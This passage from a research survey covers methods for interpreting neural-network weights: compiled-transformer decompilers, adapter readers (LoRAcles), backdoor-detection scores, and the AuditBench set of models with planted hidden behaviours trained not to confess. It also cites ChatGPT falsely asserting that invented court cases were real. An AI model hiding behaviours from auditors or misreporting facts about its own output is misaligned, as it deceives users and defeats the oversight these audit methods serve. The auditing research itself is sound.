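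The reader adapts the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, to take weights as input and write RASP programs. Each weight matrix becomes one token, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), for example, becomes 1, 0, 0, 2, followed by numbers that give its shape, position and function, and then zeros to fill the list. A compiled transformer has between 8 and 42 matrices. The reader writes each line of the program as four tokens, one for the function and three for its inputs.

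Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one, the reader predicted each token with the correct preceding tokens as context. In the other, the context was its own earlier output, as it would be in real use.

| Share of the reader's programs that | Given the correct beginning | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| match the original exactly | 30% | 26% |
| run without errors | 60% | 91% |
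| behave like the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports exact recovery for over 30% of programs and equivalent behaviour for over 70%, each the better figure in its column. Surprisingly, the reader matched the programs' behaviour much more often without help. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that seeing its own earlier lines lets the reader stay consistent with them. Suppose a program begins with two lines, A and B, whose order doesn't matter, and the reader would put B first. With help, it writes B, is then shown the correct first line, A, and writes B again, so its output is B, B and lacks A.

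The 26% understates what the reader achieved, because different programs can compile to the same weights. In one case the original program took the absolute value of a variable, and the reader wrote "x if x is positive, otherwise 0". Both versions were right because the variable was a count and so was never negative. The 73% overstates how well the reader explained the weights, because a program can have the right behaviour and the wrong algorithm. Behaviour is also easier to match than code. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% had identical code.

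The reader has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it reads. At that ratio, a reader for GPT-3 would need 175 trillion weights. The reader's output also isn't easy to use, since even a program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person some minutes to understand.

### Mass-produced image classifiers

The 60,000 image classifiers that Atkinson trained have less tidy weights than compiled transformers. Each began as a copy of the same network of 1.2 million weights, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Atkinson reset the last 400,000 weights in each copy to random values and retrained them to recognise a particular kind of object. Atkinson hoped that every classifier would build on the same existing features, so that the reader would have fewer irrelevant differences to deal with.

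When reordered copies of the networks were added to its training data, the reader's first guess was correct for 71.3% of new classifiers, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 kinds of object. This reader has 400 million weights, again about a thousand times as many as it reads.

Atkinson then trained a small number of classifiers to recognise two kinds of object. A reader that could identify what a classifier responds to should put both kinds at the top of its list. The reader had at least one of them in its top two guesses for 28.8% of these networks, but both for only 1.4%. Its top ten contained both for only 8.1%. These results are well above chance, so some of what the reader learned carries over, but most of its accuracy depended on the networks being like those it was trained on.

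To test what information the reader was using, Atkinson also reordered neurons, this time without moving their connections with them. This changes the network's behaviour but keeps the same numbers, so their average and spread stay the same. For example, the two-neuron network with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 returns x. Swapping only the first two weights gives −1, 1, 1, −1, and the network then returns −x.

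A reader that relied only on what the weights compute would do no better than chance on scrambled classifiers, while one that relied only on the statistics of each layer would do as well as before. With one layer scrambled, the accuracy of Atkinson's reader fell but stayed well above chance, and it fell further with each additional layer. So some of the reader's correct answers on the ordinary classifiers probably came from traces that an object leaves in the statistics of the weights, rather than from what those weights compute.

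### A language model as the reader

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses an existing language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, so that people can ask about a network in English. The model reads transformers that sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. Each transformer has about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers.

Before asking the language model any questions, Kabra and colleagues tested whether it could use the weights by training it to predict a network's output. Each row of a weight matrix enters the model as one token, tagged with the matrix it comes from. The model first had to learn to multiply a matrix by a list of activations. On a ten-way version of this task, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for some 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. It never learned the task without the tags.

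Kabra and colleagues next asked the language model for the result of a whole MLP layer in one pass, and accuracy stalled at 45%. In a transformer, such a layer adds its result to its input h, so the output is h + m(h), where m(h) is what the weights contribute. For example, if the answer is the position of the largest number, h is (5, 1) and m(h) is (−1, 2), then the output is (4, 3) and the answer is the same as for h alone. A classifier given only h scored 45.1%. The language model had learned this shortcut and never learned to process the weight matrices. Without the comparison to that classifier, 45% on a ten-way choice would have looked like partial success at reading weights.

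Splitting the computation into steps raised accuracy on new networks to 99.0%. For each run of the small network, the language model makes five passes and does one matrix multiplication in each. Ordinary code does everything else, including adding the layer's input back in. This shows that a language model can take in weights and calculate with them, but not that it can explain them. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that code can also do the multiplications exactly, but they wanted to know only whether the model could learn to do them.

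In the second half of the study, Kabra and colleagues stopped simulating networks and trained the model to answer 17 questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons (neurons that do nothing) or unusually large weights in its attention layer. They trained it on about 4,400 networks, some normal and others with harmless defects they had introduced, so they knew the right answers. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which had never appeared in training, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a single suspicion score.

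Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well such a score separates tampered networks from clean ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two tampered networks score 9 and 4, and two clean ones score 6 and 1. The tampered network scores higher in three of the four tampered-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

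The language model reached an AUROC of 0.93 on one kind of tampering and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, some of them designed to be hard to detect from the weights. At the setting that caught 94% of networks with the first kind of tampering, the model also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 1 in 100 networks had been tampered with, a check of 10,000 would flag 94 tampered networks and 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be real.

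Simple statistics did well only on the kinds of tampering they suited. In the test with four kinds, one handmade statistic scored 0.93 on the first, ahead of the language model's 0.89, but close to 0.5 on two others, where the language model scored 0.74 and 0.77. The language model never scored that low on any of the four. However, Kabra and colleagues did not compare it with a small reader trained on the same networks, so it isn't clear that a language model is needed.

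The model also seems to rely on statistics more than on what the weights compute. When Kabra and colleagues started from the version that had learned to simulate networks, the AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Starting from that version helped with a few questions about attention but led to errors on others. They conclude that the model detects statistical signs that tend to accompany a backdoor, not the backdoor's mechanism. The method is hard to extend to larger networks because feeding in whole matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million weights, and it is unknown whether compressed versions would keep the relevant signs.

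### Deriving the program instead of predicting it

Trained readers learn to predict explanations from examples of other networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an explanation from the network itself, without paired examples. They apply the method to small transformers that learned their tasks by ordinary training.

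Attention depends on several matrices multiplied together. One turns tokens into the network's internal numbers, and others compare those numbers between positions. The internal numbers have no obvious meaning, but multiplying all the matrices together eliminates them and gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, whose entries show how strongly each token attends to each other token. Repeating this layer by layer produces a program in a dialect of RASP that computes exactly what the transformer does. The match is exact only if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal numbers.

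The exact program is far too long to be an explanation, because it follows every path through the network. The program for a transformer with four layers of four attention heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts that hardly affect the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations such as "select the same token". The resulting three-line program averages the tokens into a histogram, uses the histogram as scores, and outputs the character with the highest score. The program for a one-layer transformer trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to three.

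They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Success correlated with length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150.

| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
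|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (such as sorting, copying) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (such as balanced brackets) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues had expected this pattern, since earlier work suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. They attribute the failures to the networks, which probably rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program describes. That is plausible for the six networks that also failed on longer inputs, but less clear for the five formal languages on which the network generalised and the method still failed. The method can miss a short program that exists, for instance when it can't replace layer normalisation, as happened with one of the bracket languages.

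Every line of the program comes from the network's own weights, so this method can't produce one that merely resembles programs in a training set, as a trained reader can. But nobody knows the true program of a trained network, so Huang and colleagues can check theirs only against the network's behaviour. A 90% match also allows the program to give a different answer from the network on one input in ten. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

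### Writing the weights by hand

Tracr can compile only what RASP can express. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead have an AI agent write the weights directly. The agent, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gets a description of a task and a file in which to set a transformer's weights. It is not allowed to train the network. It sees the network's score and revises the weights, repeating this for 30 to 50 rounds.

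On 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, all 26 runs produced networks that were right on all 2,000 new test examples. The agent mostly translated textbook algorithms into weights. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, for instance, its network repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, the smaller of A and B). Starting from 12 and 8, this gives:

(12, 8) → (4, 8) → (4, 4) → (0, 4) → (4, 0)

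The answer is 4. The network does each step with three ReLU neurons and repeats it 1,000 times, enough for the three-digit numbers in the test. The three neurons could compute ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A) and ReLU(A). The first two add up to |A − B|, as in the absolute-value network, and the third minus the first gives the smaller number.

Language tasks have no textbook algorithm. To judge whether a film review is positive, the agent wrote 1,515 word patterns by hand, plus a rule that reverses positive evidence after a negation. The agent did better than always giving the most common answer on three of four language tasks, but not on the fourth, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

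Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the networks have short explanations. Claude described each one in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description and the task. The rebuilt algorithmic networks were all fully accurate, but accuracy alone is weak evidence that the descriptions helped, because the fresh session might have solved the task without them. However, the rebuilt networks had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, compared with about 2,000 times for networks built without a description, so the descriptions must have contained some information about how the originals were built.

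This produces weights and explanations together, as Tracr does, and could in principle supply a weight reader with training pairs that don't depend on RASP. The explanations would be less certain than Tracr's, because an agent, unlike a compiler, may write weights that don't do what it says they do. Mehta and colleagues relied on a language model to audit the results for such mismatches, and they expect that stronger agents will still need checking.

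### What compiled weights leave out

Thurnherr and Riesen say the tidiness of compiled weights is one of the main obstacles to using their reader on real networks. They suggest compressed versions of compiled networks as an intermediate step.

Lindner and colleagues had already tried compression on two programs. They kept the compiled blocks unchanged and trained one extra matrix to compress each token's list of numbers into a shorter one. The fraction program still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The compiled version marks a number's target position by switching on one of several entries, while the compressed version seems to store the position as a single number. So the RASP program no longer described the network exactly, even though most of the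 network's weights still came from the compiler.

Baker trained readers on 150,000 compressed networks, selected so that each stayed close to its original program's computation. Producing them took over 20,000 hours of processor time. Readers with 377 million, 125 million and 42 million weights memorised the training networks instead of learning to decompile new ones, and one with 10 million did so only somewhat less. Baker attributes this to compression leaving slightly different noise in every network, which lets a reader recognise individual examples. Adding random noise to the data and hiding some of the inputs during training didn't prevent the memorisation. The reader trained on uncompressed networks had got 73% of tokens right, so much of its success probably depended on how cleanly Tracr lays out the weights.

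Compiled programs may also be the wrong ones to learn from. The Tracr program for sorting counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. The trained transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled writes the sorted list one number at a time, each time looking for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Both methods sort correctly, and RASP-like code can describe both. But how often each kind of program appears in a randomly generated dataset depends on how the generator works, rather than on what training tends to find. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for an interpretability method, rather than full validation.

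## Reading the weight changes of fine-tuned language models

Labelled weights are less scarce for fine-tuning, because the researcher chooses what it teaches. If someone trains an adapter on ten documents about stone-crushing machinery, a summary of those documents reasonably describes what the adapter contains. A program can repeat this thousands of times with other documents, producing pairs of weight changes and descriptions from real language models instead of tiny compiled ones.

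The label describes the training data, though, and the adapter may not have learned everything in that data. It may also have learned something nobody meant to teach, such as the documents' tone. A reader trained on these labels learns to infer what the training data contained, which explains the weights only to the extent that the adapter learned that content. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) also uses weight differences with known labels, but trains fine-tuned models to describe their own changes.

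### From an adapter to a description

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the "LoRAcle", to take an adapter as input and answer questions about it in English. They first train many adapters, each on a small set of documents from ordinary pre-training text. Then they train the LoRAcle, without hand-written labels, to answer questions about an adapter's documents when it gets only the adapter.

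An adapter for a large model still contains millions of numbers, so it has to be compressed. The model card for a public version, *LoRAcle*, gives the steps for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights:

1. Train about 13,400 adapters of rank 16, each for only 16 training steps on its own documents.
2. Apply the singular value decomposition to every weight change, which splits it into terms σuv, and keep the 16 strongest terms.
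3. Keep one of the two patterns, u or v, from each term. These are the "direction tokens".
4. Insert the direction tokens into a copy of the original model and train that copy to answer questions about the documents.

This model passes a list of 2,048 numbers for each token from layer to layer. Some matrices read from that list and others write to it. In step 3, the LoRAcle keeps the input pattern v for a matrix that reads and the output pattern u for one that writes. For the earlier rank-one adapter with B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (2, 0, −1), the direction token is A scaled to length one, (0.89, 0, −0.45), if the matrix reads from the list, or B scaled to length one, (0.45, 0.89, 0), if it writes to the list. With 7 kinds of matrix, 48 layers and 16 terms, each adapter becomes 5,376 direction tokens.

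Each direction token has 2,048 entries, the same number as the model's activations, so the two can be added. The prompt contains 5,376 question marks as placeholders. After an early layer, ordinary code rescales each direction token to the length of the activations at its placeholder, then adds it to them. Rescaling discards the exact strength σ, so only the order of the terms indicates which were stronger. Training changes only the reader's own adapter, which has about 214 million weights.

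This design has two drawbacks. A direction token has meaning only for the base model it came from, so every new base model needs a new reader. Each token also keeps only half of a term, so it shows what a changed matrix responds to or what it writes, but not how the two are connected. According to the card, the reader usually gets the topic right but can attach the wrong name to a correct event. The missing half may contribute to this error, but nobody has tested whether it does.

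### Checking that the answers depend on the adapter

A language model can write a fluent description of an adapter without using the adapter. The simplest test for this is a wrong-adapter control, which involves giving the model a different adapter's tokens and checking whether its answers get worse. The card reports this control for 181 adapters that the model had not seen in training.

| Direction tokens given to the reader | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of each correct token |
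|---|---|---|
| from the right adapter | 1.80 | 17% |
| random numbers | 2.49 | 8% |
| from another adapter | 2.68 | 7% |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the reader assigns to the next token of the correct answer. A loss of 1.80 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.80), or about 17%. The right tokens roughly double the probability compared with random ones. Another adapter's tokens give a higher loss than random ones because they lead the reader to the wrong topic.

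The control has also exposed readers that didn't work. The card for *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* describes a first version whose loss was the same with the right and the wrong adapter. It had never learned to read the tokens, because their sizes varied by a factor of 32 between adapters of different ranks. Fixing the sizes raised its score on a benchmark of planted behaviours from 0% to 48%. The Hugging Face user ceselder reports a similar failure with another base model, Olmo 3, in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*. Doubling the usual size of the direction tokens raised the difference in loss between right and wrong adapters from about zero to 0.54 nats.

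### AuditBench

A lower loss shows that the weights affect the answer, but not that the answer names the right behaviour. Checking whether it does requires models whose behaviour is known. AuditBench is a set of 56 such models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Its creators planted each behaviour with either documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of planting method and training method.

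De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles are the best method so far on AuditBench. For one public checkpoint, ceselder (2026) reports in *blessed_run_2* that the reader named the planted behaviour in at least one of six answers for 78.6% of the models, but only 56.0% of the individual answers were right. If every answer had an independent 56% chance of being right, at least one of six would be right for more than 99% of the models. So the errors must cluster, with some behaviours found almost every time and about a fifth of the models missed in all six answers. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't tell which of the six answers to believe.

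The reader found behaviours planted with documents more easily than those planted with transcripts. In the checkpoint's breakdown, it succeeded on 71% and 50% of the document-trained models, and on 57% and 43% of the transcript-trained ones. The two figures in each pair are for different ways of training the models not to confess. The advantage for documents fits how LoRAcles are trained, since their training adapters also come from documents. Grading against loose paraphrases of the planted behaviours inflates scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5, according to the card for *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*.

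De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained LoRAcles for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B and found that performance rose smoothly as the number of training adapters increased to 100,000, though they think further gains may require refining the method. In a smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of adapters from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of AuditBench models with at least one correct answer from 14.3% to 30.4%.

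The quality of the adapters can matter as much as their number. In *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, ceselder trained readers on adapters that imitate invented personas. Readers trained on 11,000 adapters scored 52% when the adapters had learned only from text that a model wrote in character, no better than with 1,000. They scored 73% when the adapters had instead learned from the probabilities that the model gave to its 20 most likely next tokens. This may be because the probabilities carry more information about a persona than the chosen words do, so each adapter matches its label more closely.

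LoRAcles also work to some extent outside AuditBench. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles can detect the small changes caused by subliminal learning and describe some behaviours from a full fine-tune, which can change every weight. They also call LoRAcles the first tool with any real success at naming the trigger of a semantic backdoor, which is the kind of content that sets off a hidden behaviour. The *blessed_run_2* checkpoint gave four answers for each of 20 backdoors. It named the trigger at least once for 60% of the backdoors, and in 30% of all answers.

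They also warn that LoRAcles are prone to hallucination and reveal only the most salient changes. LoRAcles consistently fail to detect emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. ceselder reports one such model that no LoRAcle of this type detected.

### Reading an adapter or running it

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compares reading an adapter's weights with attaching the adapter to its base model and running it. The adapters encode "skills", documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words that tell a language model how to do a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Putting a skill into an adapter saves space in the prompt, but people can no longer read or edit it. Swadha and colleagues try to recover the document from the adapter.

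For their main test, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) turned each document into an adapter of 21.8 million numbers for Qwen3-8B. To score a recovered document, they listed the original's key instructions and had an AI judge look for each one. A fully stated instruction counted as one point and a partly stated instruction as half a point. A document that fully states three of ten instructions and partly states two would score 40%.

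They tried three kinds of reader. The first encodes all the adapter's numbers into a learned prompt for a language model, which then writes the document. The second uses fixed calculations to find the words the adapter's directions point to, retrieves similar lines from other skill documents, and writes a document from these words and lines. The third, the Executing Writer, attaches the adapter to its base model and adds a small trained adapter on top, so the adapted model itself writes the document.

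| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With a wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar training document | no | 26.9% | not tested |
| Write from keywords and retrieved lines | no | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Write from a learned encoding of the weights, plus keywords and lines | no | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter plus keywords and lines | yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

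The last column shows that replacing the encoded adapter with the wrong one changed almost nothing, so the learned encoding's score came from the keywords and lines that the writer also received. Without that column, the encoding would look about as good as any other way of writing from the weights. When the Executing Writer was given the wrong adapter with text from the right skill, its output still followed the adapter.

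Copying the most similar document did better than either way of writing from the weights, partly because seven of the 37 test skills had near-copies in the training data. On the other 30, copying recovered 15.3% and the Executing Writer recovered 37–40%. The original document did not support 39% of what the Executing Writer wrote, compared with 54% or more for the other methods. Exact scores are uncertain because there were no human labels and a second AI judge gave scores 7 to 21 points higher, but both judges ranked the Executing Writer first.

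### The adapter gap

Weight changes contain enough information to identify the skill, despite the low scores for reading them. A small network trained to match adapters with documents picked the right document out of 237 candidates for each of the 37 test skills. Different skills' weight changes are very similar overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 (identical directions give 1), but subtracting the average adapter leaves a distinct remainder for each skill. Of the 40 words that this remainder points to most strongly, 73% occur in the skill's own document, compared with 11% in other test documents.

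Knowing which document an adapter holds is easier than writing that document, however. To measure how much a writer learns from an adapter, Swadha and colleagues use the adapter gap. For a document of n tokens it is the average, over many skills, of

(1/n) · [ln p(document, given the right adapter) − ln p(document, given a wrong one)],

where p is the probability that the writer gives to the original document. This is the wrong-adapter control as a number, and it is zero if the writer ignores the adapter. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 converts nats into bits.

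| What the writer gets from the adapter | Gap (nats per token) | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned encoding of the weights | 0.001 | about 1 |
| Keywords and retrieved lines | 0.127 | about 180 |
| The running adapter, with keywords and lines | 3.645 | about 5,260 |

One bit can answer one yes-or-no question, while naming one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. The encoding can carry more than this, because when Swadha and colleagues trained on only eight skills, the writer learned to rely on the adapter completely. But it failed to learn a general rule for turning weights into text. The figure for the running adapter is somewhat inflated, because a wrong adapter misleads the writer. Compared with no adapter, the running adapter adds about 2,000 bits.

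The one-bit result also depends on the encoding. The public LoRAcle reads only weights too, and its losses with right and wrong adapters differ by 0.87 nats per token, or about 1,250 bits per 1,000 tokens. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a LoRAcle answers questions about an adapter's training documents rather than writing out a whole skill, and the one-bit writer already had the keywords and lines, so its encoding had less to add. But the number of training adapters was similar, and the difference is too large to support a general claim that learned readers get almost nothing from weights. Swadha and colleagues say that better encoders might close part of the gap.

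Running the adapted model helps because an adapter affects a model only through the products ΔW·h, where h is the activations that reach that layer. A reader given only the numbers in ΔW has to learn, from a few thousand examples, what the rest of the network would do with these products. The base model already computes this when it runs, so the Executing Writer only has to learn how to make the adapted model write the document. Kabra and colleagues had the same difficulty with much smaller networks, when their language model couldn't learn to simulate a whole layer in one pass.

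Running a model reveals only the behavior that the chosen inputs bring out, so an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may miss the backdoor. Kabra and colleagues make this their main argument for reading weights.

### Adapters trained only on behaviour

The Executing Writer works best on adapters that were trained to store the document's text. Swadha and colleagues also trained new adapters to recite skill documents word for word, including 41 for skills from a public benchmark. At rank 64, the Executing Writer recovered 90–93% of the instructions in these 41 documents. The recovered documents also helped the base model on 323 tasks that depend on the skills. It scored 55.5% without a document, 77.0% with the original, and up to 75.1% with a recovered one.

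Most adapters are trained without a description of what they are supposed to do. To imitate these, Swadha and colleagues had the base model answer about 240 requests per skill with the skill's document in its prompt. They then trained an adapter to give the same answers without the document. The adapters worked reasonably well, giving about half the benefit of the original document. But the Executing Writer recovered only 1–2% of the instructions from them, less than the 8% it recovered in the wrong-adapter control, and the documents it wrote didn't help the base model.

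The writer was trained only on adapters that contained their documents, which partly explains this failure. In a smaller setting, Swadha and colleagues trained another writer on 45 behavioural adapters. It memorised their documents and recovered only about 7% from new adapters. The researchers suggest trying several hundred adapters. Still, the results show that recovering stored text is a different problem from working out a rule that a model follows. The 39–44% in the main test also mostly measures recovery of stored text, because the hypernetwork had originally learned to store documents in its adapters.

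For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues used an AI agent that runs the base model and the adapted model side by side, looks for differences, and writes a skill from them. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The base model won 25% of the games on its own, 81% with an adapter trained on expert play, and 58% with the agent's written skill.

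In the wrong-adapter control, skills that the agent wrote after studying an adapter for an unrelated task led to wins in 52% of games, and the difference from the result with the right adapter could easily be chance. When the agent could test and revise its drafts over five rounds, it did as well without an adapter as with one. A capable agent can work out how to do chores without the adapter, so a good description of the behaviour needn't have come from the weights.

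The adapter mattered when nobody could have guessed its behaviour. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a tool for running software, into configuration files with arbitrary conventions. The agent's written skills gave exactly the right file in 21% of cases with the real adapter and in none with a wrong one. Other adapters made the model play ALFWorld with a pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's skills stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never the wrong one. The base model rarely followed these rules when it read them, so the game scores make the descriptions look much worse than they were.

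### Simpler ways to use the weight difference

Some methods only predict properties of an adapter instead of describing it. Han and colleagues convert adapters to their standard form, then train a small transformer to make these predictions. For image-generator adapters trained on photographs of celebrities, it predicted facial attributes in the training data with an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple network given the raw adapter weights scored 0.52. GLNet, which relies on its architecture instead of a standard form, also scored 0.90.

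Language adapters were harder for the same method, which scored only 0.61 at identifying the emotions expressed in an adapter's training texts. But its predictions of adapters' scores on a set of science questions were off by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Estimates like these could help people search large collections of adapters without running them, though a predicted test score doesn't show how the adapter gets its answers.

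Other methods use the singular vectors (the patterns u and v) directly, without training a reader on paired examples. *Watch the Weights* uses the strongest ones to monitor and control fine-tuned models. This requires no data resembling the fine-tuning data, which developers often don't release. Auditors have also reduced every weight change in AuditBench models to its single strongest term and then run the resulting models. This made most behaviours planted with documents easy to find, but few of those planted with transcripts. One proposed explanation is that the strongest term holds the planted behaviour and weaker ones hold the training against confession, but nobody has confirmed it.

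Singular vectors can also mislead. Swadha and colleagues translated the strongest directions of their ALFWorld adapters into words, and the command "inventory" came out at the top for the adapter with the inventory habit. But "inventory" and most of the game's other commands were also at the top for the adapter without the habit, so the word was not evidence of it. They then ran the adapted and base models, took the difference in activations, subtracted the average over three adapters, and translated the result. In one layer, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the habit and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose that layer after seeing the results, so the comparison looks cleaner than it would in a real audit, but this is another case where running the model made the adapter easier to read.

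### Whether narrow fine-tuning makes the task too easy

Most of these adapters learned one narrow thing, and narrow training may leave unusually obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 33 fine-tuned models, including models with false facts, risky financial advice or a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens. The average difference still indicated what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary".

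They gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at finding specific details. Adding the average difference to a model's activations also made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to love cats began to write about cat coffee.

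Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake on every input, even where cake is irrelevant. Removing this constant bias made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models with broader training, such as chat assistants.

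The study found the traces in activations, so it doesn't directly show that weight readers depend on them. But the difference in activations comes entirely from the difference in weights, and a reader trained on adapters for small sets of documents would probably learn to detect a constant bias towards one topic. If broader fine-tuning doesn't produce that bias, the reader may have learned to rely on a signal that is missing from more broadly fine-tuned models.

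LoRAcles partly answer the objection, since they work on some full fine-tunes and on AuditBench, whose models were also trained not to confess. Their success with subliminal learning is weaker evidence against the objection, because Minder and colleagues also found a readable trace in a model trained that way. On 22 models chosen to be unlike its training data, the *blessed_run_2* checkpoint gave the right answer only 27% of the time. De Schamphelaere and colleagues largely accept the limitation and say that LoRAcles are less useful beyond narrow fine-tunes because they detect only the most salient changes.

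A direct test would be to plant the same behaviours again with ordinary text mixed in and check whether the reader remains accurate. Training a reader for broad fine-tuning would be harder than testing one, because the labels would no longer be easy to produce. A researcher can easily summarise ten documents about stone-crushing machinery, but may not know what a model learned from a million varied conversations, even with access to all of them.

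## The argument that a model's account of itself is not evidence

A weight reader for broadly fine-tuned models would need labels that nobody knows how to write. Asking a model to explain itself requires neither labels nor a second network. Suppose a language model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 408, and a user asks how it got there. It will probably write that it multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4 and added the results. That method works, and the model may have used it. But there is an argument that the reply is no evidence that it did:

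1. A self-explanation is another output of the same network.
2. The network does not receive its weights as input. They affect the explanation only through the activations they cause.
3. Ordinary training rewards text that people find likely or good, and does not check it against the mechanism.
4. Human writing supplies plausible explanations for almost any task.

Therefore, without an independent check, a fluent explanation does not show what the weights compute.

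### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024) goes further in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that a model asked to explain an earlier output simply runs again and predicts more text. A real account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the first output. If the model can't access these while writing the explanation, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to explain, and defines them as statements that are not, and cannot be, grounded in the mechanism.

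Whatever leads a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to defend that answer. Sarkar's cautionary example is the New York lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that they were real and that legal databases contained them.

A report can still be informative when it comes from the network it describes. A car's fuel gauge is part of the car, and it is informative because the fuel level moves the needle. Similarly, a model's self-explanation is informative if the process it describes has that kind of effect on the explanation.

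A model's explanation of its answer may not be evidence of how it produced that answer, because the transcript alone can be enough to write the explanation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a model given another model's conversation could continue it as if it had written the earlier replies. A model given someone else's "17 × 24 = 408" can explain it as fluently as if it had done the multiplication itself. If the explanation would be the same whoever did the multiplication, it is not evidence of how this model did it.

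### What can reach the explanation

The two-neuron network for the absolute value receives only x as input, not its own weights. It gives the same outputs with the weights 1, −1, 1, 1 as with the weights 2, −5, ½, ⅕, so nothing computed from the outputs could tell the two versions apart. But their activations differ. For x = 3, the neuron h₁ has the value 3 in the first version and 6 in the second, and an extra neuron connected to h₁ could detect this. The weights can therefore affect a report indirectly, through the activations.

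Transformers have such a route by design. While a model writes its explanation, its attention layers can read the activations at earlier positions, including those where it worked out the answer. Later text doesn't change these activations, so they are the same numbers that produced the answer. But each layer can read only what entered that same layer at earlier positions, so what the last layer computed there can affect later text only through the token the model output.

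Sarkar's impossibility claim fails because it depends on the model having no access to its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted activation patterns for known concepts into models, and the best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is direct evidence that models can sometimes report on their activations, but it doesn't show that their ordinary self-explanations rely on this ability. Every word a model writes depends on its activations somehow, but its explanation of how it multiplied is informative only if the explanation would have been different had the model multiplied differently.

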